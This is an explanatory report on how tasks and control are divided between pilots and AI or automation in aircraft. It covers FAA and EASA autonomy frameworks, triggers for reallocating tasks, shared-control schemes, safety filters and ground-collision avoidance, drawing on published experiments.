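Giving a whole aircraft a single level of autonomy groups together tasks that may need quite different safeguards. The FAA therefore insists that designers automate tasks, not aircraft, and considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements. No single level describes the AI in the example airliner, because it performs an approach under supervision on two engines, cannot perform one on a single engine, and never communicates with air traffic control.

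Even for a single function, regulators rank autonomy by different criteria. EASA mainly uses the authority the machine holds, while the FAA uses how far the task depends on a pilot. For example, a learned model might clean up sensor readings in the background, with no direct connection to the crew or to any decision. EASA would put it at Level 0, the bottom of its scale. Read literally, the FAA's definitions would make it autonomous, because no pilot supervises the task or has any means of performing it.

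EASA's levels are also hard to apply consistently because they combine a system's authority with its ability to converse, and the two can vary independently. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places COMBI between 2A and 2B because the crew can question its suggestions and, to a degree, negotiate with it. But COMBI only suggests airports, and the crew chooses one and flies there. Under EASA's main test, a system that leaves all decisions and actions to the user belongs at Level 1.

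Regulators still need a way to decide which requirements apply, and a short label is convenient for that. EASA uses its levels to select the objectives that an applicant must meet. The FAA's categories are a better basis for describing a cockpit because they apply to one task at a time and specify whether a pilot has to watch. But classifying tasks one by one can miss their combined complexity. The FAA acknowledges that this complexity can be a serious risk even if each task is simple, because a pilot has to understand all the automated tasks together.

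### The argument over "teaming"

The FAA wants designers, pilots and airlines to stop describing automation as if it were a person. In its framework, the FAA states that "Automation is a tool, not a person" and recommends avoiding words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because personifying a system can give people a wrong idea of what it can do. The FAA separately lists over-reliance among the risks of automation, and a pilot who overestimates a system is likely to rely on it too much.

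EASA starts from the work the human and machine will do together. If they can change the division of tasks in flight, each needs current information about the aircraft, the plan and the other's part in it, and they need a way to propose and agree on changes. EASA's human-factors objectives HF-01 to HF-03 and HF-08 therefore cover systems that share a picture of the situation with the human, negotiate and propose alternatives, while HF-09 covers changes to the division of tasks.

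EASA accepts part of the FAA's point. In Issue 02, it says AI systems have "situation representation", not situation awareness. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A situation representation is the information a machine holds about the same things, such as a height of 1,000 feet, a crosswind of 18 knots and a limit of 15. The machine can compare the numbers without understanding why a pilot would worry about them. But EASA still uses "shared situation awareness" for both the human and the AI system, "for ease of reading", which is the habit the FAA wants people to drop.

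### What the experiments support

The FAA has good reason to worry about misplaced expectations. A captain can reasonably expect a first officer who performed a procedure correctly yesterday to do so again today. It would be a mistake to expect the same of the language models that Yuan and colleagues tested, because their results varied from run to run.

It's less clear that the word "teaming" creates such expectations, and the FAA's framework cites no experiment showing that it does. The EUROCONTROL paper notes that advanced language models can feel like people to their users. A pilot may get this impression from a fluent synthetic voice, whatever the system is called. Pilots can also misunderstand automation that has no human qualities. According to the same paper, glass cockpits, which replaced dials with screens, initially led to a series of accidents in which automation played a part.

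A direct test would give two groups of pilots the same system, introduce it to one group as a tool and to the other as a teammate, and compare how often each group missed the system's errors. Researchers would also need to vary the system's voice and displays, because these may matter more than how it is introduced.

EASA's premise that a shared picture helps a crew has some support from FOCUS, a prototype for a single pilot who has been startled by something like a lightning strike. Startle can disrupt a person's thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects it with sensors that measure breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It also uses an eye tracker to compare where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires the pilot to look, and highlights the right instrument if the two differ. The pilot remains in charge and can switch FOCUS off.

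*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that FOCUS helped startled airline pilots quickly regain awareness and control in two simulations. The paper gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. FOCUS doesn't negotiate or fly the aircraft, and the FAA could classify it as assistive automation. The result therefore supports giving a machine information about the pilot's attention, but not treating the machine as a colleague.

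Evidence for negotiation comes from air traffic control. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a digital controller called DIRC that performs some tasks by itself and agrees with a human controller on who does what. In simulations, these pairs handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector of airspace, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. This is DLR's own claim, and it compares the pairs with an official limit, not with the same controllers using the same software under a fixed division of tasks. The gain may have come from automating routine work, with negotiation adding little or nothing.

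The evidence therefore supports sharing information more than it supports negotiating. The FAA's advice on vocabulary is still sensible because plain words are easy to adopt, even if their benefit is unproven. But replacing "teammate" with "tool" doesn't resolve EASA's questions about what information the human and the machine must have about each other.

### What the answer changes in the design

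Many requirements are the same whether the AI is a tool or a teammate. The captain must be able to see which tasks the AI is performing, know its limits and take over. The FAA wants pilots to have the information and controls to manage even unforeseen conditions. EASA requires full human oversight and the ability to override at Level 2, and both regulators leave responsibility for the flight with people. Under interdependence analysis, each party must also be able to observe, predict and direct what it needs to.

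The EUROCONTROL paper compiles 165 human-factors requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They include matters outside a regulator's usual concerns, such as staff competence and well-being. The paper reports applying them to three prototypes: FOCUS, COMBI and the tower controller's assistant. These trials suggest that design teams can use the requirements for systems at different stages of development and levels of autonomy, but don't yet show that systems designed this way are safer.

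Some requirements depend on whether the system is a tool or a teammate. A tool needs to show the pilot the state of the aircraft, whereas a teammate in EASA's sense also needs information about what the pilot has noticed and intends to do. Collecting that information may require eye trackers or heart-rate sensors. The EUROCONTROL paper warns that pilots may object, because the recordings could raise questions about their medical fitness, which is a condition of their licence.

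The two approaches conflict most over the system's freedom to propose changes. The FAA wants fewer modes and settings, and behaviour that a pilot can predict. A system that can suggest a new plan, defend it and take on different tasks gives the pilot more behaviours to anticipate. Its designers would have to show that this flexibility is worth the extra complexity.

The system's speech and the pilots' training would also differ. A tool needs only plain callouts such as "Flaps 15 set", and a human name or friendly manner would only encourage the impression the FAA wants to avoid. Pilots could learn its functions and limits as they do for any other aircraft system. For a teammate, airlines would probably also have to revise crew resource management, the training in communication, leadership and decision-making that grew out of accidents such as the 1977 collision at Tenerife. Crews now learn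 when to challenge a colleague and how to settle a disagreement quickly. With a system at 2B, they would have to practise both with a machine that can give reasons for its proposal and still be wrong.

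## Who may change the division of tasks in flight

The AI in the example airliner takes on a task only when a pilot assigns it. A more flexible system could offer to take a task, or take one without a pilot's approval. In a design with variable autonomy, the division of tasks can change during the flight, so designers have to decide who can start a change and who must agree to it.

### Adaptable, adaptive and mixed-initiative designs

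Adaptable automation changes its share of the work when the human tells it to, as when a pilot switches on an ordinary autopilot. Adaptive automation changes its share by itself, usually because some measurement has crossed a limit. In a mixed-initiative design, either party can propose a change and the other can accept or refuse it.

A system can be both adaptable and adaptive. Garmin's Autoland is adaptable when a passenger presses the button to start it and adaptive when it starts itself after detecting an inactive pilot.

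With adaptable automation, the pilot orders each change and so knows that it has happened. But the pilot must first notice the need for help and then find time to ask, which is hardest when the pilot most needs help. Adaptive automation removes the need to do either, but the pilot then has to keep track of changes the system has made. With a mixed-initiative design, the pilot does not have to notice the need for help, but every proposal is an interruption.

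Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, argue that people should keep the power to make critical decisions however capable an AI becomes. They don't discuss cockpits, where a pilot who has lost consciousness is an obvious exception. For a crew that is awake and working, their argument favours adaptable or mixed-initiative designs.

### One change, step by step

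Suppose the airline lets its AI make proposals. During a descent, the first officer is flying by hand. The controller has just changed the landing runway, and the captain is on the radio taking down the new clearance. The radios are still set for the old runway. A change of allocation could then go like this:

1. The AI detects that the runway has changed, that the radio settings no longer match it, and that the captain is transmitting.
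2. It displays a proposal to tune the radios for the new runway.
3. The captain accepts or rejects the proposal with a button.
4. If the captain accepts, the AI takes over the tuning and the captain leaves the radio panel alone.
5. A display that both pilots can see lists radio tuning as the AI's task, with the new frequencies beside it.

The proposal appears on a screen because the captain is already listening to something else. EASA recommends choosing the channel this way in its guidance on cross-checks (objective HF-04), which also calls for giving the user enough time and information to veto a decision. A related objective, HF-05, requires the system to process a rejection and act on it. An AI that repeated a rejected proposal every 20 seconds would not meet that requirement.

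Designers also have to decide what happens if the captain doesn't answer. For radio tuning, the system should treat silence as a refusal, since a captain too busy to reply is probably also too busy to notice that the AI has taken over the radios. Autoland has to treat a long silence as a reason to act, because it exists for pilots who can't respond.

The first officer also needs to know about the change. Two pilots hand over control aloud, so both hear it, but a button press is silent, so the captain could simply announce "AI has the radios". Changes that affect who flies the aircraft need a stricter exchange, with its own wording and timing.

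### Triggers and how they misfire

The simplest way to change the division of tasks is for a pilot to command it. This fails if the pilot doesn't see the need for help or is too startled to ask. Speech recognition can also get a spoken command wrong, leaving the captain and the AI working from different divisions of tasks. EASA suggests that the system display an input or read it back before acting, so the user can correct or cancel it.

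Flight phase is another possible trigger. The AI might take over radio tuning at the start of every descent, which pilots could learn to predict. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to events. An early clearance to descend could trigger the change while the captain is dealing with a sick passenger. A go-around, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, disrupts the sequence of phases that the schedule assumes.

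Software can also estimate a pilot's workload. EASA mentions the rate at which the user operates the system and signs of stress in the voice as ways to recognise time-critical situations. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) recorded heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen in the front of the brain during simulated missions, after a five-minute resting baseline. These signals are indirect measures of workload. Turbulence or an argument can also raise a pilot's heart rate, and a sensor can slip.

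Even an accurate estimator would raise many false alarms, because overload is rare. Suppose it checks a pilot once a minute on a ten-hour flight, and the pilot is overloaded for 12 of the 600 minutes. If it recognises 90% of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag overload correctly about 11 times and wrongly about 29 times, so nearly three quarters of its proposals would be needless. An adaptive system with the same error rate would be worse, because it would take tasks from a pilot who was managing well.

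The last trigger is leaving the operational design domain, and a safe design needs this trigger. A faulty wind sensor could set it off needlessly. More dangerously, it could fail to activate because the sensor reads too low or because the designers left a relevant condition out of the domain. EASA wants users to learn about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (objective EXP-19) and to train for the alerts this monitoring produces (EXP-18).

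Two triggers can also conflict. A workload trigger moves tasks to the machine when flying gets hard, while a domain trigger moves them back to the pilots, often for the same reason. At 1,000 feet with an 18-knot crosswind, the workload trigger might prompt the AI to offer to fly the approach for an overloaded first officer just as the domain trigger rules that out. The domain limit has to take priority, so the AI gives the crew the least help in some of their busiest moments.

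### Separate thresholds for taking and returning a task

If tasks are reassigned according to an estimate of the pilot's workload, using a single threshold can make a task go back and forth between the pilot and the AI. The AI takes the task when the estimate rises above the threshold, which lowers the pilot's workload. The estimate may then fall below the threshold, so the AI returns the task and the workload rises again.

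Suppose the workload estimate runs from 0 to 100 and handling the radios accounts for 15 points. The table's second column gives the workload the pilot would have if they did every task. The other columns give the workload the software would measure, which is 15 points lower whenever the AI handles the radios.

| Minute | Load with every task | One threshold, 70 | Take above 70, return below 50 |
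|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 72 | 72, AI takes the radios | 72, AI takes the radios |
| 2 | 74 | 59, AI returns them | 59 |
| 3 | 73 | 73, AI takes them | 58 |
| 4 | 72 | 57, AI returns them | 57 |
| 5 | 74 | 74, AI takes them | 59 |
| 6 | 71 | 56, AI returns them | 56 |
| 7 | 66 | 66 | 51 |
| 8 | 62 | 62 | 47, AI returns them |
| **Changes** | | **6** | **2** |

With one threshold, the radios change hands six times, although the demands of the flight hardly vary between minutes 1 and 6. With two thresholds, they change hands twice. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to stop a boiler from constantly switching on and off.

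The gap between the two thresholds has to exceed the workload of the task itself, plus an allowance for error. If the AI returned the radios below 60, there would still be six changes, because every reading after it takes them is under 60. If the estimate can be wrong by two points either way, a reading of just over 70 might mean a true load of 68. Taking the radios would reduce that to 53, and the next reading could be as low as 51, so a return threshold of 50 is just low enough.

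The drawback is that the pilot gets the task back later. In this example, it returns at minute 8, a minute after the load with every task included would have fallen below 70. A designer can also require a reading to last a few seconds before it counts, but then the pilot gets help later when the workload jumps.

The AI has to give up the approach, or warn the pilots, as soon as the crosswind passes 15 knots, the limit of its operational design domain. It should become available again only when the crosswind is well below that limit, perhaps after it has stayed under 12 knots for several minutes. Close to the ground there is no time for that wait, so a pilot who has taken over the approach should keep it.

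### Delegation by named plays

A captain who wants to reorganise a whole flight has no time to reassign tasks one at a time. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose delegating to automation the way a supervisor delegates to people. They treat a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions attached to tasks. Their approach relies on a hierarchical task model that the supervisor and the automation share. "Divert", for example, contains "choose an airport" and "fly there", and each of these contains smaller tasks. The supervisor can delegate a large task with a single instruction or specify its parts.

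Playbook, an interface based on this idea, is modeled on the plays used in team sports. A play is a named plan that every player has learned, so they all know what to do when someone calls its name. In the example airliner, the captain could call "engine-out diversion", and both pilots and the AI would take up their tasks under the allocation by role. The captain could also modify the play by adding "AI tunes the radios".

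Plays also reduce the number of patterns a crew has to recognise. In that diversion, either the AI or a pilot could do each of five kinds of task: the engine failure checklist, radio tuning, level flight, the flaps and gear, and the later checklists. If each can be assigned freely, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible patterns. An airline that trained its crews in four plays would have four patterns, plus any modifications it allowed.

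*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments on an early version. Participants directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoints set by hand, or both. According to the title, the flexible interface improved performance. The experiments concerned one person supervising robots, so they are stronger evidence for the method of giving orders than for its use by an airline crew. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a research company, still described the body of research on people supervising unmanned vehicles as small.

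A play can also be a poor fit for the situation. An engine failure combined with smoke in the cabin might not match any play exactly, and a crew that has rehearsed the closest one may follow it even where it doesn't fit. Pilots therefore need to be able to delegate single tasks as well, and to practise doing so.

### Misreading the pattern in force

EASA's objective HF-09 requires designers of a collaborative system to enable the system to change the division of tasks, accept a change, or both. The guidance distinguishes "macro" adjustments, such as the pilot telling the AI to handle communication for the rest of the flight, from "micro" adjustments, such as the pilot asking it to run one check because the pilot is busy on the radio. The pilot starts the change in both examples, but the objective's wording also allows the AI to start one.

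A small adjustment ends when the check is done, but a large one stays in effect, so the crew can forget it an hour later. The guidance also lets airlines tailor the system to their operations. This is convenient, but a pilot who changes airlines could bring the wrong expectations to the same type of aircraft.

Objective HF-27 deals with errors in what EASA calls human-AI resource management, by analogy with crew resource management. The first error it lists occurs when a user doesn't follow the allocation pattern, which leads to misunderstanding between the human and the system about what each is doing. Designers should make clear which pattern is in force and list all the tasks for each side. HF-27 also covers poor cross-checking, because replacing one person with an AI removes someone who used to catch mistakes.

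A separate passage, on errors of omission, describes a user who believes the AI will perform a task that the pattern assigns to the user. This could happen with the landing gear after an engine failure. The captain might believe that tasks are divided by capability, which would make lowering the gear the AI's job, when they are actually divided by role, which makes it the captain's. The gear would then stay up while the captain waited for the AI to lower it.

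The landing checklist should catch this if a pilot answers it by looking at the gear lights, but not if the pilot answers from memory or from an assumption about what the AI did. A display that shows only "AI active" wouldn't help, because that is true of both patterns. The display needs a line that reads "Landing gear: captain".

More flexibility also means more messages to acknowledge and actions to approve. EASA expects this to make slips, such as pressing "accept" when the pilot meant to reject, more significant. Pilots are likely to start approving routine proposals out of habit, so a proposal to tune a radio shouldn't look the same as one to fly the aircraft.

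### The Black Hawk's crew switch

An experimental Black Hawk helicopter has a physical switch that indicates how many pilots are aboard. Sikorsky, a Lockheed Martin company, developed the aircraft's automation with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Sikorsky's director of innovation, Igor Cherepinsky, called the control the "210 switch", according to the defence news outlet C4ISRNET. The name fits the company's aim of flying with "two, one or zero crew", stated in Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Flies Black Hawk with Optionally Piloted Vehicle Technology* (2019).

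Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022) describes a flight at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in February 2022. While the helicopter stood on the runway, a pilot moved the switch from two to zero and got out. The helicopter ran its checks, took off, flew for 30 minutes around simulated buildings and landed. After it shut itself down, two pilots climbed in, set the switch back to two and taxied away. At a demonstration that October, the pilots again landed before selecting zero, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter*.

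The switch therefore exists, and crews have used its two-pilot and no-pilot settings. These accounts describe no flight at the one-pilot setting and no change of setting in the air. The lead test pilot was speaking about the future when saying that the system "will allow" pilots to switch modes at any point in a mission.

The US Army received a newer version, the H-60Mx, in March 2026. FlightGlobal's *Sikorsky delivers first autonomous-capable H-60Mx Black Hawk to US Army* lists autonomous, reduced-crew and conventional modes for both helicopters. The Army planned to test the H-60Mx with a reduced crew and with no crew, according to Military Times' *US Army to demo first crew-free Black Hawk* (2026). Those tests could provide the missing evidence about a single pilot.

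The advantage of changing an allocation with the switch is that a person sets it deliberately and anyone in the cockpit can see its position. But the number of pilots doesn't determine who tunes the radio or watches for other aircraft. The switch also shows only the last selection, so it would still read two if one of two pilots fainted.

### Experiments on monitoring and awareness

Fixed automation can leave people less prepared to take over when it fails, and flexible allocation could help. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with help ranging from none to full automation by an expert system (software that recommends or makes choices). When the software failed, participants who had been working with more automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide. Endsley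 and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively observing decisions instead of actively working them out.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In a cockpit, that is roughly the difference between comparing diversion airports and choosing one.

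One remedy is to give the task back to the pilot from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants flew three 30-minute sessions in a simplified flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. They also had to catch the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had monitored poorly took it over, and control groups never did.

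All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had received the task back detected significantly more failures than before. Returning the task on a fixed schedule worked as well as returning it based on individual performance, which is encouraging because a fixed schedule needs no sensors and pilots can predict it. An airline could have a pilot take over a task during a quiet part of the cruise. Each return still requires two transfers, so the crew would be more vigilant but would have more opportunities for confusion.

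### Experiments on who makes the change

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) compared two ways of switching a tracking task between manual and automatic control. In one experiment, an adaptive system switched the task in response to electrical signals from the participant's brain. In the other, participants used an adaptable system to switch it themselves. Those with the adaptive system reported less workload and knew more about the instrument readings. Deciding when to automate evidently added to the workload. This is evidence that pilots do not always do better when they control the change, although the two experiments had different participants.

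The 2026 study by Paul and colleagues is closer to military flying. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on missions that included strikes, in-flight refuelling and avoiding missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that proposed to take over and waited for them to accept or refuse.

| Average result | No assistance | Pilot-activated autopilot | AI proposes |
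|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Strikes missed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The researchers conclude that dynamic allocation improved performance and reduced workload, but the figures come from a pilot study and are weak evidence. All three percentages fit as few as 24 strikes per condition, and with 24 the AI's advantage over the autopilot is a single strike. The listed order of flights also puts the AI last in each of two rounds of the same mission, so practice may explain some of the gain. The AI could also fly to the next objective, while the autopilot only managed altitude and heading, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who started the change from the effect of how much the automation could do.

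In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied an automated pilot that changes its behaviour without human approval. Their 28 participants acted as analysts, classifying ships from a simulated aircraft that an automated pilot flew. A simpler version of the pilot followed a search pattern, and the analyst had to set new waypoints to avoid armed ships. A more autonomous version avoided these ships by itself. It reduced damage to the aircraft, particularly when there were many ships, but missions took longer.

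When there were many ships, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation with the simpler system, compared with 44.4% with the more autonomous one. With few ships there was no difference. Some of the gap may reflect the questions themselves, since the examples differ between conditions: one asks for a number of ships and another for the emptiest part of the search area. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at their workstation just as much with either system, so if the loss of awareness is real, a trigger based on where people look would not have detected it.

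When the avoidance software couldn't find a safe path, it gave no warning, and the aircraft flew into range of enemy weapons unless the analyst intervened. Participants lost trust in the software afterwards, and Agbeyibor and colleagues think this lower trust better matched its real reliability. An airliner's crew can't learn a system's limits that way, so the software has to report when it has no solution.

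### Manual skill, and what carries over to airline crews

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Although the pilots seldom practised manual flying, their aircraft control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots may therefore lose more skill if an AI takes over navigation and diagnosis than if it only moves the controls.

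A workload trigger could worsen pilots' loss of skill. It gives tasks to the machine whenever the flight becomes demanding, so pilots would mostly practise the easy parts. Returning tasks to pilots on a schedule would preserve some practice, but airlines would still have to train them for the hard cases in a simulator.

The effects found in these experiments on shared control probably run in the same direction for airline crews, since professional pilots also watch reliable machines and miss rare errors. The sizes of the effects don't carry over. Most participants weren't airline pilots, and they used unfamiliar systems for minutes or hours. Airline pilots know their aircraft and follow cross-checking procedures, which should help them. But researchers have to make automation fail often enough to measure detection, while a crew might work with an AI co-pilot for months before it made a serious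 mistake, and would have little reason to expect one.

The experiments also mostly paired one person with one machine. In the example airliner, the captain can accept a change that the first officer hasn't noticed, and a study with single participants can't measure how often that would happen. Measuring it would require full crews flying long simulated routes on which the division of tasks changes several times and the AI nearly always works.

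## Shared control and the last word

It makes little difference to a radio whether the captain or the AI tunes it. Steering is harder to share, because a pilot and an AI can act on the controls in the same second and command different things. Designers can choose among three arrangements:

- In **traded control**, one party steers at a time. An ordinary autopilot works this way: either the pilot flies by hand or the autopilot flies.
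- In **blended control**, a computer combines the inputs of both parties into a single command.
- In **protective intervention**, one party steers and a separate system does nothing until the aircraft nears a danger. It then limits or replaces the command.

The choice also affects who prevails when the pilot and the machine disagree.

### What blending does to a disagreement

The simplest blending rule is a weighted average:

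u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_AI

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft, and a is the AI's share, from 0 (the pilot alone) to 1 (the AI alone).

Suppose another aircraft appears ahead at the same height. The pilot commands +2 degrees of pitch to climb over it, while the AI commands −4 degrees to pass beneath it. With a = 0.5, the result is:

u = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1

The nose drops by one degree, which neither party intended. Either the climb or the steeper descent might have worked, but a shallow descent may not clear the other aircraft. Adjusting the shares doesn't solve the problem. At a = 1/3, the two inputs cancel and the aircraft continues straight ahead.

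A pilot who feels the nose drop will probably pull harder. To get the intended +2 while the AI holds −4, the pilot would have to command +8. If the AI then disengaged, the aircraft would receive all 8 degrees at once.

Blending works better when the pilot and the AI agree on the manoeuvre and differ only in the amount. If the pilot commands +2 and the AI +3, a result of +2.5 is acceptable. An average is safe only when every command between the two inputs is also safe, which is often not the case when an aircraft has to go around an obstacle.

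### Ways to avoid the bad average

Traded control prevents two conflicting commands from being averaged into a bad one, because only one party's command reaches the aircraft at a time. But it requires a handover each time the other party takes over, and there may be no time for one when traffic is ahead.

Another remedy is force feedback. The AI pushes on the pilot's stick with a motor, and only the stick's position controls the aircraft. In the traffic example, the pilot would feel the stick pressing forward while pulling it back, and could yield or pull harder. The pilot can therefore notice the disagreement at once and, if strong enough, decide the outcome. But the pilot can't tell from the force why the AI disagrees, and a startled pilot might give way to a push in the wrong direction.

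A safety filter changes a command only if it would take the aircraft too close to a limit. In the neural-network control system described in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), the filter checks each command against the limits of a permitted area and the risk of collision, and replaces any command that fails either check with the closest safe one. A safety pilot watches and can switch to manual control at any time, and a separate monitor makes the same switch if the aircraft breaks preset limits. Regulators are interested in this architecture, called run-time assurance, as a way to approve learned components.

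Some filters use a barrier function, written b, which is positive while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the boundary. One common rule allows b to shrink only in proportion to what remains:

rate at which b falls ≤ α·b

Suppose b is the height in feet above a safe minimum, and α is 0.1 per second. At 500 feet above the minimum, the filter permits a descent of up to 50 feet per second, or 3,000 feet per minute. At 100 feet above it, the limit is 600 feet per minute. The filter wouldn't alter an ordinary descent of 700 feet per minute until the aircraft was about 117 feet above the minimum.

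Designers also have to choose whose commands the filter limits. A filter on the AI's output leaves the pilot's authority intact, but the same filter on the pilot's stick would be a form of envelope protection and could block a deliberate maneuver.

### Limits that drift with the fault

A filter can fail if the automation it is supposed to restrain can change the filter's limit. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, describe this weakness in systems that adjust their help to the pilot's workload. They measure workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of the command's rate of change. A filter keeps workload between an upper and a lower bound. The lower bound is needed because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

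In an earlier method by the same researchers, software calculated the bounds from the current state of the pilot and aircraft, which the automation had already influenced. If the automation's help is faulty, it throws the flight off and shifts the bounds too, so the filter keeps letting the faulty help through.

As a simplified example, suppose a pilot's workload is 40 on some scale, and the filter acts when it rises 10 points above its recent average. A fault adds two points a minute. After ten minutes the workload is 60, but the average has risen almost as much, so the filter has never acted. If the limit had been fixed at 50, ten points above the pilot's workload without the AI, the filter would have acted after about five minutes.

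Uzun and Yildiz correct the drift by calculating the bounds from a model of the pilot and aircraft flying without assistance. The model starts from the same state as the real flight and follows the same target. A second constraint keeps the real flight close to the modelled one:

eᵀWe ≤ η²

Here e is the difference between the real and modelled states, W is a matrix that weights its components, and η sets the permitted size. The constraint forms a tube around the modelled path. The researchers calculate how much the change in workload could differ inside that tube and widen the workload bounds accordingly. Their system adds the automation's command to the pilot's, so setting the automation's command to zero leaves the pilot flying normally. They prove that zero assistance always satisfies the constraints, so the filter always has an acceptable command available.

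They tested the method on a simulated F-16 following a changing pitch target. Normal assistance copied the modelled pilot's commands. The four faults were a steadily growing error, a frozen command, a reversed command, and a command amplified 35 times.

| Assistance | Change in tracking error without the filter | Change with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Growing error | +13.8% | +0.9% |
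| Frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The changes are relative to the pilot flying alone. The filter contained all four faults but removed more than half of the benefit of normal assistance. With these settings it was far more than a last resort, since it altered the command 57.7% of the time even when nothing was wrong.

No human pilots took part, and the modelled pilot was a simple equation. The method also depends on knowing what the pilot is trying to do. If the crew began a go-around while the model was still following the approach, the real flight would leave the tube for a good reason. The equations also omit gusts, which would push the aircraft away from the modelled path. The paper makes a strong case against calculating limits from the assisted flight alone, but it doesn't yet provide a filter ready for a cockpit.

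### Air-Guardian and the pilot's attention

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried using attention to decide who steers. Their system, Air-Guardian, compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the camera image that most influence a neural network flying the same route. An eye tracker records the pilot's gaze, and an algorithm called VisualBackProp marks the influential parts of the image on a saliency map.

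According to *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2022), the pilot makes the control decisions when the pilot's and the guardian's attention patterns match, and the guardian takes over when they differ. In some tests, another network trained to imitate human pilots supplied the "human" pattern.

The researchers tested the system with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadrotor (a small four-rotor drone). They measured the rewards accumulated during each flight and the length of the path to the target. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* reports that the system reduced risk and reached target points more often, but gives no figures. According to the paper's abstract, the system was especially effective when too much information had distracted the pilot.

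A pilot who looks at a fuel warning while the network's attention is on the runway isn't necessarily making an error, because the warning may be the more urgent problem. The eye-tracking results of Agbeyibor and colleagues also suggested that matching attention doesn't prove understanding. Mismatched attention is therefore reasonable grounds for prompting the pilot, but weak grounds for taking the controls.

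Pilots would also need to know when the guardian is steering. MIT News reports feedback that an indicator, such as a bar, could show this. Without one, a distracted pilot might look up and start correcting a manoeuvre that the guardian had begun.

### Hard and soft limits

In a protective design, either the pilot or the computers have the last word, depending on which prevails at the limit. Airbus fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits in normal operation. For example, the computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

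Hard limits let a pilot demand the maximum without having to judge where it is. To avoid hitting a mountain, for example, the pilot can pull the stick fully back and rely on the computers to keep the aircraft from stalling. Soft limits let the pilot exceed the limit when staying within it would be more dangerous, provided the pilot recognises this and has the strength and time to act.

Autopilots already tend towards the soft approach. SKYbrary's *SE032* (2022) describes a safety measure for new aircraft designs in which the autopilot and autothrust should yield to significant manual inputs. The measure is intended to reduce fatal loss-of-control accidents. A pilot who grabs the controls in an emergency wouldn't have to find the disconnect button first.

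### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Neither kind of limit prevents a pilot from flying a sound aircraft into a hillside. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent such crashes. It relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, and it starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin.

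The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains the usual design. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain below. If a collision is highly likely, the monitor triggers a controller that flies an escape manoeuvre. On fighters, the manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and climb. Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply but can turn tightly, so their systems can also make a climbing turn to the left or right.

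The design follows three priorities in strict order:

1. Do no harm. If the system can't verify the aircraft's attitude, it switches itself off.
2. Do not interfere. It stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid the ground.

The system's purpose ranks last among its priorities because pilots disable a system that keeps interrupting them, and then it protects nobody. An unnecessary recovery, called a nuisance fly-up, can also disorient a pilot who was managing well. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. It discusses using a pilot-activated recovery system to help set the nuisance criteria.

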